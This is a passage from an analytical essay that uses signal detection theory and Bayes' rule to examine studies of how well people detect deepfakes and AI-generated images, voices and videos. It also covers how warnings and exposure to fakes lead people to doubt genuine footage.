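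The r/RealOrAI challenges that Elmas collected make a convenient example. The forum caught 95 of 119 fakes (79.8%) and flagged 55 of 166 real items (33.1%). The z values are 0.836 and −0.436, so:

d′ = 0.836 − (−0.436) ≈ 1.27

c = −½ (0.836 − 0.436) ≈ −0.20

The forum is therefore moderately good at telling fake from real and leans slightly towards "fake". The same calculation works for any study that reports both rates, such as the experiment by Kamali and colleagues, who sorted the flaws in AI pictures into five groups. They showed people images from three diffusion models, the kind of generator behind most current image tools. Participants were right about 76% of the AI images and 74% of the real photographs, according to a May 2025 report in Kellogg Insight, the magazine of Northwestern University's business school.

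| Test | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamali and colleagues, images | 76% | 26% | 1.35 | −0.03 |
| Elmas, forum verdicts on mixed media | 80% | 33% | 1.27 | −0.20 |
| Mai and colleagues, speech | 73% | 32% | 1.07 | −0.08 |
| *As Good as a Coin Toss*, mixed media | 39% | 35% | 0.09 | +0.33 |

The bottom row shows why accuracy on real items alone is misleading. People in that test correctly called 64.6% of the real items real, but they also called about 61% of the fakes real, so their verdicts contained almost no information about which items were fake.

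The rows are only roughly comparable. Elmas's figures describe the verdicts of whole threads, while the others describe individuals. They also pool many people's answers, which usually makes d′ a little lower than the typical individual's because some people are more suspicious than others. The direction of the bias still makes sense. Members of a forum for spotting AI lean towards "fake", and people browsing something like a news feed lean towards "real". Mai and colleagues suspect that their listeners rejected so many real clips partly because the instructions told them to expect deepfakes.

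Anna, from the earlier example, had a hit rate of 100% after reading the frightening article, and 100% has no finite z value. Researchers commonly handle this by adding half an answer to the hits and to the false alarms, and one to the number of items of each kind. With that correction, Anna's d′ falls from 0.88 before the article to 0.71 after it, and her c falls much further, from −0.23 to −1.03.

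The 54% that Das reports seems to be a hit rate, not the share of all answers that were right, because Das describes it as how often people identify AI-generated images. If so, people perform close to chance only if they also call about half of real photographs fake, which would give a d′ of 0.10. If they call only 20% of real photographs fake, their d′ is 0.94, and they would be right about 67% of the time on an even mix of real and fake images.

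The fall from 71% to 54% is easier to interpret. If the same people judged old and new images in one mixed test, both d′ values share a false-alarm rate, which cancels out when one is subtracted from the other, so d′ fell by about 0.45. A loss of that size would cut the best score members of r/RealOrAI could achieve on an even mix of real and fake from 74% to 66%.

### When fakes are rare

Someone scrolling through a feed mostly wants to know how likely a thing is to be fake if it looks fake. Neither d′ nor c answers that, because the answer also depends on the base rate, the share of fakes among the items the person meets. Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, set out the calculation, which is an application of Bayes' rule:

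share of "fake" verdicts that are right = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ [hit rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)]

In Elmas's sample, 42% of the items were fake, and 95 of the forum's 150 "AI" verdicts (63%) were right. Suppose the forum had the same error rates on an ordinary feed where only one item in ten was fake. Out of 1,000 items, it would catch 80 of the 100 fakes but also flag 298 of the 900 real items, so only 80 of its 378 "AI" verdicts, about 21%, would be right. If one item in a hundred were fake, about 2% of the "AI" verdicts would be right.

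For people who can't tell fake from real at all, the formula gives the base rate. Lewis and colleagues point out that such viewers can rely only on their prior beliefs. The participants in the magazine's test did only slightly better than people who can't tell at all. In a feed where one item in ten is fake, an item they called fake would have an 11% chance of being fake.

When fakes are rare, a viewer can do better by demanding stronger evidence before calling an item fake. The threshold that gets the most answers right is c = ln[(1 − base rate) ÷ base rate] ÷ d′, where ln is the natural logarithm. With one fake in ten and the forum's d′ of 1.27, c is about 1.73, very far towards "real". A viewer using this threshold would catch about 14 of 100 fakes, wrongly reject about 8 of 900 real items, and be right 90.6% of the time, compared with 90% for someone who believed everything.

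So moderately good judges who met few fakes would gain almost nothing from trying to spot them, which supports Levine's defence of believing by default. But the calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Mai and colleagues mention a bank manager in Hong Kong who took a call from what sounded like a company director he knew, asking for $35 million in transfers. The manager had sent $400,000 before he realised something was wrong. If the director had been real, a few minutes of suspicion would have done little harm.

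The relevant base rate is also the share of fakes among items similar to the one being judged. Fakes may be rare in a whole feed but common among, for example, dramatic pictures posted by anonymous accounts in the first hour after a disaster. Source cues can therefore improve a verdict even if the viewer sees nothing wrong in the picture, because they change how likely the picture was to be fake before the viewer examined it.

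### How the test affects the score

An even mix of real and fake items makes scores easy to read, because guessing gets 50%. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues showed each of 2,203 students 100 real faces and 100 synthetic ones, and Mai's listeners also heard about equal numbers of real and fake clips. In theory, the mix doesn't change d′. But people who expect many fakes will probably lower their threshold for calling something fake, so their false-alarm rate may well be higher in a laboratory than in daily life, where most of what they see is real.

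The choice of items matters at least as much. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues made their test harder by removing synthetic faces with visible artifacts, and Kamali and colleagues' participants did much better on pictures that nobody had selected. In one study that Pehlivanoglu's team reviewed, viewers detected 71% of the deepfake videos that earlier raters had found easy and 25% of the very difficult ones. The review calls the 25% below chance, which is true only if the viewers also called more than a quarter of the real videos fake. If they called 10% of the real videos fake, for example, they did better than chance.

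Most of the tests also remove the context around the item. The magazine's researchers deliberately left out captions, likes and other people's comments, and participants had no way to check a source. Mai and colleagues used recordings of one person reading generic sentences, to keep outside cues from helping. Mai's team notes from earlier work that people judging fake videos of politicians draw on what they know about politics, and that the task is harder without that knowledge. Scores near 50% are therefore mainly evidence that people can no longer rely on artifacts. We can conclude little from them about how people would do if the item were absurd or the account obviously dubious.

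The magazine's researchers reasonably defend their approach by arguing that many people scroll through feeds without thinking critically, and that feeds increasingly offer little context anyway. A stripped-down test is therefore a fair model of someone watching a muted video for three seconds, but a poor model of someone seeing the Pentagon picture, which came with a claim about a famous building and the names of the accounts that posted it.

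Several other choices raise scores:

- More time. In the experiment by Kamali and colleagues, accuracy rose the longer people could look. Mai's listeners could replay clips as often as they liked, and a £1 bonus for the top half encouraged them to try hard.
- A real item to compare with. Mai and colleagues gave some listeners pairs of clips of the same sentence, one real and one synthetic, and asked which was fake. They were right 85.6% of the time. Choosing between two items is easier than judging one, but a d′ of 1.07 predicts only about 78% on such pairs, so hearing the same words twice probably helped as well. A person who gets a suspicious phone call has no second clip.
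- Training. According to Macdonald (2026), in *Six features can help you spot AI-generated faces*, training people to look at the right features nearly doubled how accurately they spotted AI faces. Mai's listeners improved only slightly after hearing five examples of fakes.

People can catch more fakes after training partly because they have become more likely to call anything fake. Mai and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people who saw examples of synthetic faces and learned about common errors caught more of the fakes but also rejected more of the real faces. A test that uses only AI faces can't separate this bias from better detection, so judging a course also requires the false-alarm rate, which is the share of real faces that people call fake.

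A talent for recognising faces does not guarantee much skill at spotting fake ones. ANU's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) describes a test of 125 people, 36 of whom had an exceptional ability to recognise faces. TechSpot reports that the participants with average ability did only slightly better than chance.

### When nobody mentions fakes

Every score so far comes from people who knew that some items might be fake. Lewis and colleagues ran an experiment with UK adults in which some participants didn't know this. The clips showed the actor Tom Cruise, and one was a high-quality deepfake that the visual effects artist Chris Ume had already made public. Everyone first watched a minute of a real interview with Cruise to learn how he looks and talks.

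One group of 361 people watched five genuine clips. Another group of 354 watched four of those clips and a deepfake, which came fourth. The researchers told neither group about fakes, and afterwards asked whether they had noticed anything out of the ordinary. Of those who saw only genuine clips, 34.1% said yes, compared with 32.9% of those who saw the deepfake.

A third of people found something odd in a set of ordinary videos, and adding a fake didn't increase that share. Groups of this size could have missed a real increase of five or six percentage points, but not a large one. The question was also vague, so a person could answer yes because of a strange remark or a bad haircut, and such answers would hide a small number of people who had noticed the fake. Even so, the experiment is closer to real life than a quiz, and its result fits Levine's truth-default theory.

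Another 365 people watched the same videos as the deepfake group, but the researchers explained to them what deepfakes are, warned them that at least one of the five videos was a deepfake, and afterwards asked which. Only 21.6% picked the deepfake and nothing else. Nearly half picked more than one video, so the warning made many of them suspicious of genuine clips.

It is unfair to the participants to compare the 21.6% with the 20% that someone would get by picking one video at random, because they could pick as many videos as they liked and an answer counted as correct only if it was right about all five. A person who judged each video separately with 74% accuracy would get all five right only about 22% of the time. Slightly more than half of the participants picked exactly one video, and about two in five of those picked the deepfake, which is twice the rate for guessing. This suggests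 that people who have been warned have some ability to find the fake, though they also flag many real videos as fake. Participants' confidence, familiarity with Cruise and social media use had no clear connection with whether they got it right.

Lewis and colleagues conclude that a warning does not enable people to look closer and see the flaws for themselves, so a label works only if people trust whoever applied it. That conclusion is probably a little too strong, given the results of the people who picked one video. The experiment also can't measure exactly how much the warning helped, because the people without a warning answered a different question. It tested only one fake of one actor, and the researchers chose a clip with neutral content, so viewers had no outrageous statement or impossible event to make them suspicious.

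## What happens when the false content is believable

In an experiment by Lewis and colleagues, a fake Tom Cruise said nothing odd, and people who saw it were no more suspicious than people who didn't. Other experiments, which vary how believable the content is or keep it believable throughout, suggest that most people accept a fake that fits their expectations, and that those who catch it rely mainly on flaws in the voice or picture, which better generators remove. It is less clear how much harm such fakes do, because a fake that only confirms what people expect gives them little reason to change their minds.

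### Three speeches Nancy Pelosi never gave

Hameleers and colleagues' July 2022 experiment is probably the closest anyone has come to removing the implausibility cue without changing anything else. A visual effects specialist made three deepfakes of Pelosi from the same real footage, changing her speech but keeping the setting, tone and length the same. She appeals for unity in the plausible version, attacks her own party in one implausible version, and praises the Republicans in the other. The polling company Kantar recruited 601 Americans, with an average age of 52.5, who each watched one of the deepfakes or an authentic video of Pelosi.

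To avoid suggesting that the video might be fake, the researchers had participants write a few sentences about their thoughts after watching it. They then sorted the answers by whether the writer accepted the video as authentic, doubted it, was sure it was fake, or wrote about something else, such as disliking Pelosi. Two coders who sorted the same tenth of the material agreed on 95% of it.

Of the people who saw the plausible fake, 69.6% accepted it, 7.4% doubted it and 3.7% were sure it was fake. For the implausible fakes, the figures were 38.5%, 18.7% and 20.5%. In total, about 11% of viewers doubted the plausible video or were sure it was fake, compared with 39% for the implausible ones. The odds of doing so were 5.13 times as high for an implausible fake (95% confidence interval 3.45 to 7.63). It made little difference whether Pelosi attacked the Democrats or praised the Republicans.

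People also gave different reasons. The percentages below probably cover only participants who expressed doubt, and one person could give several reasons.

| Reason for doubt | Plausible fake | Implausible fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Pelosi is insincere or dishonest | 40.0% | 29.6% |
| The video seems artificial or manipulated | 15.6% | 41.8% |
| The views clash with Pelosi's known views | 5.8% | 47.1% |

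The middle row is the most surprising. Participants rated the videos as similar in quality, yet those who saw an implausible one were much more likely to complain that it looked or sounded artificial. Some mentioned the voice, and one said that the lips didn't match the words. The message seems to have made people suspicious, and they then found flaws, some of which were presumably in the plausible video too. Shi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their eye-tracking study, where viewers' expectations led them to look for anomalies that would confirm their guess. The specialist may also have done a slightly worse job on two of the videos, since new words need new lip movements. But if suspicion does make people look harder, a forger with a believable script can get away with worse technique.

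Viewers of the plausible fake also noticed oddities, but they attributed them to Pelosi. Some thought she was reading a script. One wrote, "She looked a little weird, like she was saying this under duress." This viewer may have been accurately describing a lip-synced face without suspecting that it was synthetic.

An out-of-character speech was far from a reliable warning, though. Nearly two in five viewers accepted a speech in which Pelosi attacked her own party or praised the other. About a quarter of participants couldn't correctly identify afterwards what she had said, and people who haven't taken in a message won't notice that it is out of character.

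The researchers expected people to be more willing to accept a fake that suited their party, but found no significant difference between Republicans and Democrats. The estimate is so imprecise that a large difference could still exist. People who said they cared about accuracy were no better at telling the deepfakes from the authentic video.

The evidence has two gaps. Hameleers and colleagues compare the authentic video only with all three deepfakes pooled, and find far higher odds of acceptance for the authentic one. They don't report how many people questioned the authentic video, so we can't calculate a d′ for the plausible fake alone. They also chose Pelosi, one of the best-known politicians in the country. They argue that however good AI becomes, viewers may still become suspicious when a message doesn't fit what they know of the speaker. That is reassuring for fakes of Pelosi, but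 few people know enough about their county treasurer to notice a mismatch.

### Judging by the words and judging by the voice

Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*. In five experiments with 2,215 recruited participants, they found that people rely more on how something is said than on what is said.

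The researchers used 32 short speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden, averaging 21 seconds. Half were real. For the other half, the researchers wrote a script, had a voice actor read it, and used software to fit the president's lips to the words. Each speech could appear as a transcript, a sound recording, a silent video or a video with sound. In the first experiment, in 2021, participants knew that half the speeches were fake and learned the right answer after each one. They correctly judged 57% of the transcripts, 64% of the silent videos, 81% of the sound recordings and 86% of the videos with sound.

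People who had only the words did little better than guessing, but they couldn't use plausibility to spot the fakes in this test. The researchers had balanced the speeches so that the president said something out of character about as often in the real ones as in the fake ones. A participant who rejected every out-of-character speech would therefore have got about half of them right. Outside the laboratory, it is evidence of fakery when a politician says something very unlike them, so the result doesn't show that common sense about politicians is nearly useless.

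The false speeches were also fairly mild. The team avoided sensational content in case the clips spread outside the study. When 84 people rated how well each speech matched the speaker's politics, the ratings for the in-character and out-of-character groups differed by less than half a standard deviation. A speech that clashed more with the speaker's politics, such as Biden praising Trump's tax returns, would presumably have been easier to identify as fake from a transcript.

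The researchers put the same test on a public website, where 41,313 people took it, about three-quarters of them from outside the United States. They got 43% of the transcripts right, which is worse than guessing. They must often have mistaken real speeches for invented ones and vice versa.

For a 2023 experiment, the researchers improved the deepfakes and gave each one two soundtracks, one by a voice actor and one by a text-to-speech program trained on the president's voice. The 302 participants caught 83% of the fakes with an actor's voice and 72% of those with a synthetic voice, and they correctly accepted 86% of the real speeches. Sensitivity (d′), which measures how well people tell fake from real, fell from 2.03 with the actor's voice to 1.66 with the synthetic one. Because the scripts were the same, this is the cleanest measure of how much a better voice helps a forger.

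Later in 2023, 1,006 more people judged speeches with the synthetic voices. Another 200 people wrote what came to mind without being asked about authenticity, and the researchers counted the answers that expressed suspicion.

| Format | Correct in 2021, actors' voices | Correct in 2023, synthetic voices | Fakes suspected without prompting | Real speeches suspected without prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
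| Transcript | 57% | 58% | 7.3% | 4.8% |
| Sound only | 81% | 65% | 13.0% | 8.6% |
| Video with sound | 86% | 74% | 32.4% | 6.0% |

The two "correct" columns aren't strictly comparable, because the 2023 participants didn't know how many speeches were fake and got no feedback. Still, the advantage of hearing the speech over reading it shrank from 24 percentage points to 7. Without prompting, people suspected about a third of the fake videos, which is better than Levine's truth-default theory might lead us to expect. But half the participants had first seen an obvious deepfake, in which a man's face visibly changes, and they went on to suspect more of both the fake and the real speeches.

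Realistic pictures make a false voice more convincing. In another experiment, Groh and colleagues kept the genuine footage and changed only the sound, using either the president's own voice or an actor's. People were right about 80% of the time with or without the picture, but they said "actor" 55% of the time when they only listened and 45% when they also watched.

Participants may have used plausibility more than the averages suggest. The hardest deepfake to catch in the 2023 video test had Trump speaking of his phenomenal respect for women, which is close to things he has said in public. The easiest were two older clips of Trump, which 97% of people identified as fake. In one he announces the eradication of AIDS, and in the other he says how easily deepfakes could make him say ridiculous things. The real video that people doubted most showed Barack Obama talking to the Russian president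 Dmitry Medvedev without realising that the microphone was on. These are only the extremes of 60 videos, and they differ in more than their content. But they are consistent with people judging partly by whether the speaker would say such a thing, which would help them spot absurd fakes but mislead them about surprising real videos.

### Ordinary scenes

The fakes that Kamali and colleagues made in 2024 also showed mostly believable things. The researchers wrote prompts for scenes like those in real photographs, generated more than 3,000 pictures and kept 450 that didn't look AI-made at first glance. They put these on a public website with 149 real photographs. The team collected 749,828 answers from 50,444 people, counting a follow-up with new pictures.

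Two of the team's five types of flaw, violations of physics and sociocultural implausibilities, are close to what people would notice through common sense. Both were rare among the 218 generated pictures that people had identified as fake less than 80% of the time. More than half of these pictures had functional flaws, such as slack guitar strings, about half had anatomical flaws, and 39% had stylistic flaws, such as waxy skin. Only 20 broke the laws of physics, and 12 showed something socially or culturally unlikely. Physical and sociocultural flaws were therefore too rare to show how much they help people spot fakes, and the team gives no accuracy figures for them. Participants' comments followed a similar pattern, with 61% mentioning anatomy and 4% mentioning anything sociocultural.

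In 2024, people still caught about three-quarters of these fakes, because the flaws were enough to expose them even when the content was ordinary. How well people did also depended on the scene, how much time they had and who had chosen the picture.

Crowded scenes give a generator more chances to make mistakes. People identified 72.7% of the generated portraits, 77.2% of the full-body pictures and 76.2% of the posed groups. Kamali and colleagues conclude that accuracy increases with complexity, but people identified only 73.4% of the candid groups, the most complex type, barely more than for portraits. The difference between portraits and posed groups is clearer among the most convincing fakes. The hardest tenth of pictures included 16% of the portraits, compared with 3% of the posed groups.

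Viewing time matters more. The researchers randomly limited how long people could look, and accuracy on the fakes rose from 72% after one second to 77% after five and 82% after 20. Accuracy on real photographs stopped improving at 77%, after five seconds. The share of fakes on which people did worse than guessing fell from 43% with one second to 17% with 20 seconds. A longer look helped most with functional flaws, perhaps because they are often outside the picture's main subject. Someone scrolling through a feed is probably closer to the one-second condition.

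AI-generated pictures are harder to identify when someone has selected them by hand. For 39 of their pictures, Kamali and colleagues ran the same prompt again at least 11 times and tested all 482 results. The pictures they had originally picked were harder to identify than 84% of the new ones. Picking by hand lowered accuracy by an average of about 8 percentage points for Midjourney, 17 for Stable Diffusion and 19 for Adobe Firefly. Only 37% of people identified one hand-picked portrait as AI, compared with 42% to 83% for twelve more attempts at the same portrait. The researchers see human selection as a bottleneck for anyone who wants to produce convincing fakes in bulk. But a forger who needs one picture of smoke over a warehouse can easily generate a few dozen and choose the best.

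These results are for generators from early 2024, and the findings of newer tests are mixed. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) tested people on real portraits and on AI portraits made by July 2025 with ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. Participants caught 84.7% of the AI portraits and accepted 85.7% of the real ones, for a d′ of 2.09, against 1.35 in the study by Kamali and colleagues. They caught 80.4% of ChatGPT-4o's portraits and 88.9% of Imagen 3's. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* seems to reanalyse data from this test. Newer generators can evidently still have a recognisable look, at least to young adults who are watching for it.

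Other evidence suggests that fakes get harder to spot as they become more realistic. Tan and colleagues cite a 2025 study of landscapes, buildings and interiors in which detection fell substantially for images from more advanced models. *Synthetic Realities* (2026) reports that participants in a video test identified only 64% of the real clips as real. They did best on clips that AI had animated from a still image, and worse on clips generated from text alone. They were also more accurate on film and historical scenes than on environmental ones. This may be because viewers can check a clip against what they know about films and history, whereas few people know what a particular forest should look like. *Synthetic Realities* instead suggests that AI landscapes are so pristine that people can easily identify them, but that would make environmental scenes easier to judge.

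### Why a believable fake may change little

Sorell (2022) argues in *Deepfakes and Political Misinformation in U.S. Elections* that deepfakes are poorly suited to political misinformation, because technical quality isn't what makes people believe a damaging claim.

Sorell illustrates how little quality matters with the recording that Ambra Battilana Gutierrez made of the film producer Harvey Weinstein using a hidden microphone. Its poor sound makes it more convincing, because people expect a secret recording to sound bad. A perfectly lit video of a politician taking a bribe might look staged.

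High quality also doesn't guarantee belief. Sorell cites an experiment in which 2,005 people saw a polished deepfake of Obama calling Trump an insulting name. Some saw a four-second clip, some a 26-second clip, and some a full version that revealed the trick. When asked whether Obama had ever called Trump that name, 14.9%, 16.4% and 16.9% of these groups, respectively, said yes. So the deceptive clips produced no more belief than the full version, although about 35% of the people who saw the clips were unsure. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, similarly found that political deepfakes were about as credible as false claims in text or audio.

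A candidate's committed supporters choose news sources that favour their side, so they may never see a damaging fake, and they are inclined to reject it if they do. Committed opponents don't need persuading. To reach undecided voters, a campaign has to know who they are, what currently worries them, and when and where to post. Wide access to deepfake tools doesn't provide this knowledge. Sorell adds that if many enthusiasts released fakes of the same candidate at once, each would make the others less credible.

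Sorell's argument assumes that a political fake has to persuade voters of something they didn't already think. A little arithmetic shows why that conflicts with being believable. Suppose a voter has some idea of how likely it is that a candidate took a bribe, and then sees a recording of it. Suppose also that the voter thinks such a recording is ten times as likely to turn up if the bribe happened as if it didn't. By Bayes' rule, the recording multiplies the odds by ten:

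| Belief before the recording | Belief after | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | +8 points |
| 24% | 76% | +52 points |
| 50% | 91% | +41 points |
| 90% | 99% | +9 points |

The recording has little effect on a voter who thought the bribe nearly impossible or was already sure of it. It has the most effect on a voter who initially put the probability of the bribe at 1 ÷ (1 + √k), where k is the strength of the recording. Here k is ten, which gives about 24%. So the most persuasive fakes show something that people half suspect. In plausibility, they fall between Pelosi's appeal for unity and her attack on the Democrats, and Hameleers and colleagues acknowledge that they tested nothing in between.

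The calculation overstates the effect of shocking fakes because it gives every recording the same strength. The Pelosi results suggest that people examine an implausible video more closely and so are more likely to dismiss it. Recordings also become weaker evidence as people come to expect fakes. If k is two instead of ten, no voter's belief moves by more than about 17 percentage points.

There is little direct evidence on how opinions change. Hameleers and colleagues don't report whether any of their videos changed what people thought of Pelosi. Sorell mentions an experiment in which a deepfake lowered opinions of a politician and the politician's party, at least among a small targeted audience.

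### Believable fakes that can still do damage

A forgery can succeed without changing anyone's opinion. A fake announcement that a candidate has withdrawn is believable, because candidates do withdraw, and it could lose the candidate votes without making anyone think worse of them. Fraud works the same way. *Deepfakes and Democracy* (Cavedon-Taylor, 2025) describes a 2019 case in which criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. An employee of a UK energy company, who knew the executive, sent $243,000 to fraudsters posing as a supplier. The fraud worked because requests for payment are routine in an office. The pictures of dented cars and receipts that Tan and colleagues tested are similar, since an insurer or a court may pay out on an unremarkable picture.

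A forger can also change one small detail of a real event. According to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026), a White House account posted a photograph of a protester in Minnesota, altered to darken her skin and show her in tears. The protester was real and it is plausible that she would cry, but the changes affect how viewers see her. The same article describes activists who used AI to "unmask" immigration officers. The invented faces can't look wrong to people who have never seen the real ones, and they could lead to accusations against a stranger who looks similar.

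The altered detail can be in the caption. *Seeing Through Deception* (2025) includes a real photograph of wolves in the snow at Yellowstone National Park, with a new caption that places a dangerous pack near popular hiking trails. The researchers made many such items to train AI models, and asked people whether the items could plausibly appear in the news or on social media. The reported scores were 98.3% for 120 items with synthetic text and 91.7% for 120 with synthetic images. Plausible misinformation is evidently easy to make, though people were judging only whether the items were plausible, not whether they were true.

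Believability also varies from viewer to viewer, so the same fake can surprise some people and confirm what others suspect. One participant rejected an implausible Pelosi video, saying that Pelosi would never say such a thing and adding, "She is all about money." That person would probably have been less critical of a video that showed Pelosi taking money. Sorell could answer that such a fake reaches only people who already dislike her, but it might still make them angry enough to donate, vote or turn up at someone's home. Sorell accepts that fakes could provoke violence among easily provoked activists, but doubts that they would provoke more of it than cruder material does.

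Forgers can also exploit Sorell's point about hidden microphones. If viewers expect a secret recording to be blurred and muffled, the forger has an excuse for low quality, which hides artifacts. Groh used clear presidential addresses and Kamali used sharp photographs, so neither tested this.

Cavedon-Taylor also challenges the trade-off, arguing that a fake can do harm even if nobody believes it. A grotesque video of a candidate may lead viewers to associate the candidate with the act, and the ridicule could lose the candidate votes. Cavedon-Taylor points out that the sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift hurt her although few people could have thought they were real. The harm to Swift is clear, but the candidate example is hypothetical, and Cavedon-Taylor says there is no evidence that deepfakes have changed an election.

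Hameleers and colleagues think the greatest danger is subtle distortions that gradually make a politician look less legitimate. That seems reasonable, since each distortion would raise little suspicion. But their believable video contained no attack on anyone, and each participant saw only one video, so the experiment can't show whether the effects of many small distortions add up.

### The experiment nobody has run

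Researchers would have to vary both artifacts and implausibility in the same test to find out how much protection people lose when the two disappear together. Hameleers and colleagues varied what Pelosi said but used only one level of technical quality, that of 2022. Groh and colleagues used in-character and out-of-character speeches and two kinds of voice, but the article doesn't break down accuracy by whether a speech was in character. The participants' answers are public, so somebody could do that analysis now, although 16 fake scripts would give only a rough result. Kamali and colleagues kept the content ordinary.

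A better experiment would use a current generator and a politician whose views people know. The fakes would range from statements everyone expects of the politician to ones nobody does, with claims people half suspect in the middle. The experiment would also include authentic clips of each kind, because real politicians do surprise people. Some participants would be told that some clips were fake, and others would only be asked what they thought of them. Everyone would also rate the politician, so researchers could compare belief in the clips with any change of opinion.

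A study comparing how often unprompted viewers suspect real videos and believable fakes would have to be much larger than the Pelosi study, which had about 150 people for each video. If 6% of viewers suspect a real speech, as in Groh's experiment, and 11% suspect a believable fake, as in the Pelosi study, researchers would need about 490 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if better generators have made the difference smaller.

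## How exposure to fakes makes people doubt real footage

In several experiments, people trusted genuine recordings less after watching AI-made videos or reading a warning about deepfakes. It is less clear whether they became worse at telling fake from real or just more likely to call any clip fake, because some of the best-known experiments used only genuine clips or never asked participants to judge a clip. In experiments that tested both real and fake clips, warnings mostly made people more likely to say "fake".

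### Two changes that look alike

Suppose a group of viewers catches 75% of fakes and wrongly rejects 25% of real clips. A year later, they wrongly reject 40% of real clips. The table shows two possible causes and their combined effect.

| What changed | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 75% | 25% | 1.35 | 0 |
| Viewers tell fake from real less well | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0 |
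| Viewers are readier to say "fake" | 86% | 40% | 1.35 | −0.42 |
| Both | 75% | 57% | 0.51 | −0.42 |

Testing these viewers on real clips alone would give 40% in either case, so it couldn't show which change had occurred. Testing them on fakes alone can also mislead. If both changes happen, the hit rate stays at 75% even though the viewers reject more than half of all genuine footage. On r/RealOrAI, hits and false alarms rose together, which suggests that people became more willing to say "fake".

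Viewers who have become too suspicious could be right more often if they relaxed, but those who can no longer tell real footage from fake would only miss more fakes. They need other evidence, such as a trustworthy record of where the file came from. Some extra suspicion is reasonable if fakes have become more common, but it becomes a mistake when it grows faster than the share of fakes.

### After watching AI videos

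Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) at the MIT Media Lab ran the most direct test of exposure in *Seeing Is Not Believing*. They divided 100 people into two groups. One first watched realistic AI-generated videos, while the control group first watched human-made ones. Both groups then watched human-made videos. The order resembles a short-video feed, where AI-generated and human-made videos follow each other quickly.

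The people who had started with AI videos were more doubtful of the genuine ones they saw later and less confident in their judgements. They also reported more disruption to their sense of what was real and felt less connected to other people. The researchers had clearly disclosed which content was synthetic, so the doubt didn't come from having been tricked.

Because the second part contained only human-made videos, the experiment has no hit rate, and its result fits either change in the table. It seems more likely that people became readier to say "fake" than that they became worse at spotting flaws, since they had watched for only a few minutes. The drop in confidence suggests that they saw how realistic AI video had become and concluded that their usual signs of authenticity no longer meant much. That conclusion would be reasonable, but it would also make them more likely to mistake genuine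 footage for fake.

The experiment had about 50 people per group, enough to reliably detect only differences of more than half a standard deviation. Effects found in small studies also tend to be overestimates. The experiment doesn't show whether the doubt lasts until the next day.

Vaccari and Chadwick's British experiment, published in 2020 and often cited by researchers on this subject, is weaker evidence than its reputation implies. It showed people a fake video of Obama insulting Trump, and Sorell uses it to argue that polish doesn't guarantee belief. Of the people who saw a deceptive clip, 35.1% or 36.9%, depending on its length, didn't know whether Obama had ever said the insult, compared with 27.5% of those who saw the full version that revealed the trick. The unsure participants trusted news on social media less. *Face Deepfakes* (2025), a review of the technology, takes this to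 mean that a deepfake reduces trust in news even when it doesn't fully mislead.

The clips raised the share of unsure viewers by 8.5 percentage points, and being unsure was associated with 0.175 points less trust on a four-point scale. Multiplying the two gives an average loss of only 0.015 points per viewer, and the clips had no effect on trust by any other route. Some people may also have answered "don't know" because they couldn't know what Obama says in private. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of experiments, counts the study as evidence that deepfakes influence beliefs about authentic information. But participants never judged a real video, so the study doesn't show whether seeing fakes makes people mistake real footage for fake.

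### After reading a warning

Warnings about deepfakes make people doubt footage even when they haven't been shown a fake. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow tested this on Americans in 2020 for *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022). They filmed an actor playing a politician who wants doctors to try essential oils on cancer before conventional medicine, and made a deepfake version of the same speech. Each of 1,396 people saw one version. Half of them also saw a warning above the clip that computer scientists were increasingly concerned about deepfakes, which can make people appear to say things they never said.

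Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that the clip was fake. Without the warning, they couldn't tell the deepfake from the real video. The warning raised the ratings by 0.5 points for the deepfake and by 0.73 points for the real video. The difference between these increases could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19), but a warning that improved people's judgement would have raised the deepfake's rating more.

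Ternovski and colleagues' second experiment used a genuine video that could look fake to people who follow politics. In it, Mitt Romney, a Republican, promises during a 2002 debate to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. All 1,925 participants knew that he was a Republican. Without a warning, 24.2% agreed that the video was fake, compared with 34.6% of those who were warned. The warning also made participants 14.1 percentage points less likely to say, correctly, that Romney had ever supported women's access to abortion.

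The Romney clip shows that the cue that protected viewers in the Pelosi experiment can also make people doubt real footage. Politicians do change their minds, and voters have good reason to want to know when they do.

The warning in the experiment appeared directly above the clip, where it can seem like a hint about that clip even though it didn't say so. Outside the experiment, most people hear about deepfakes from the news, hours or weeks before they see a surprising video. Ternovski and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and don't know how fast the effect fades. They also tested only one alarming message and caution against assuming that all information about deepfakes has the same effect.

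Later work has only partly repeated the result. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* describes three experiments in which people watched a deepfake of somebody appearing to admit guilt. A general warning about deepfakes had no effect on whether people said the video was one, but it lowered how guilty they thought the person was. They seem to have given the confession less weight without deciding that it was fake. If people treat genuine confessions the same way, a test in which they only label videos real or fake will miss part of the damage. The experiments can't show whether they do, because every confession in them was fake.

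The general warning may have failed to change verdicts because people already know that deepfakes exist. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) report that, in research to date, general warnings do little or nothing to help people detect deepfakes and often make them trust everything less.

A warning about one particular video works better than a general one. In Spearing's first experiment, 1,250 British adults read about an invented hit-and-run, and most then saw a deepfake video of a witness accusing a local politician. Those who read beforehand that the video had been flagged as a deepfake were much more likely to think it fake, and they blamed the politician less, though still more than people who never saw the video. In principle, a label like that doesn't make people doubt other recordings, but somebody has to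 know which video is fake before they can label it.

### Real scenes that look generated

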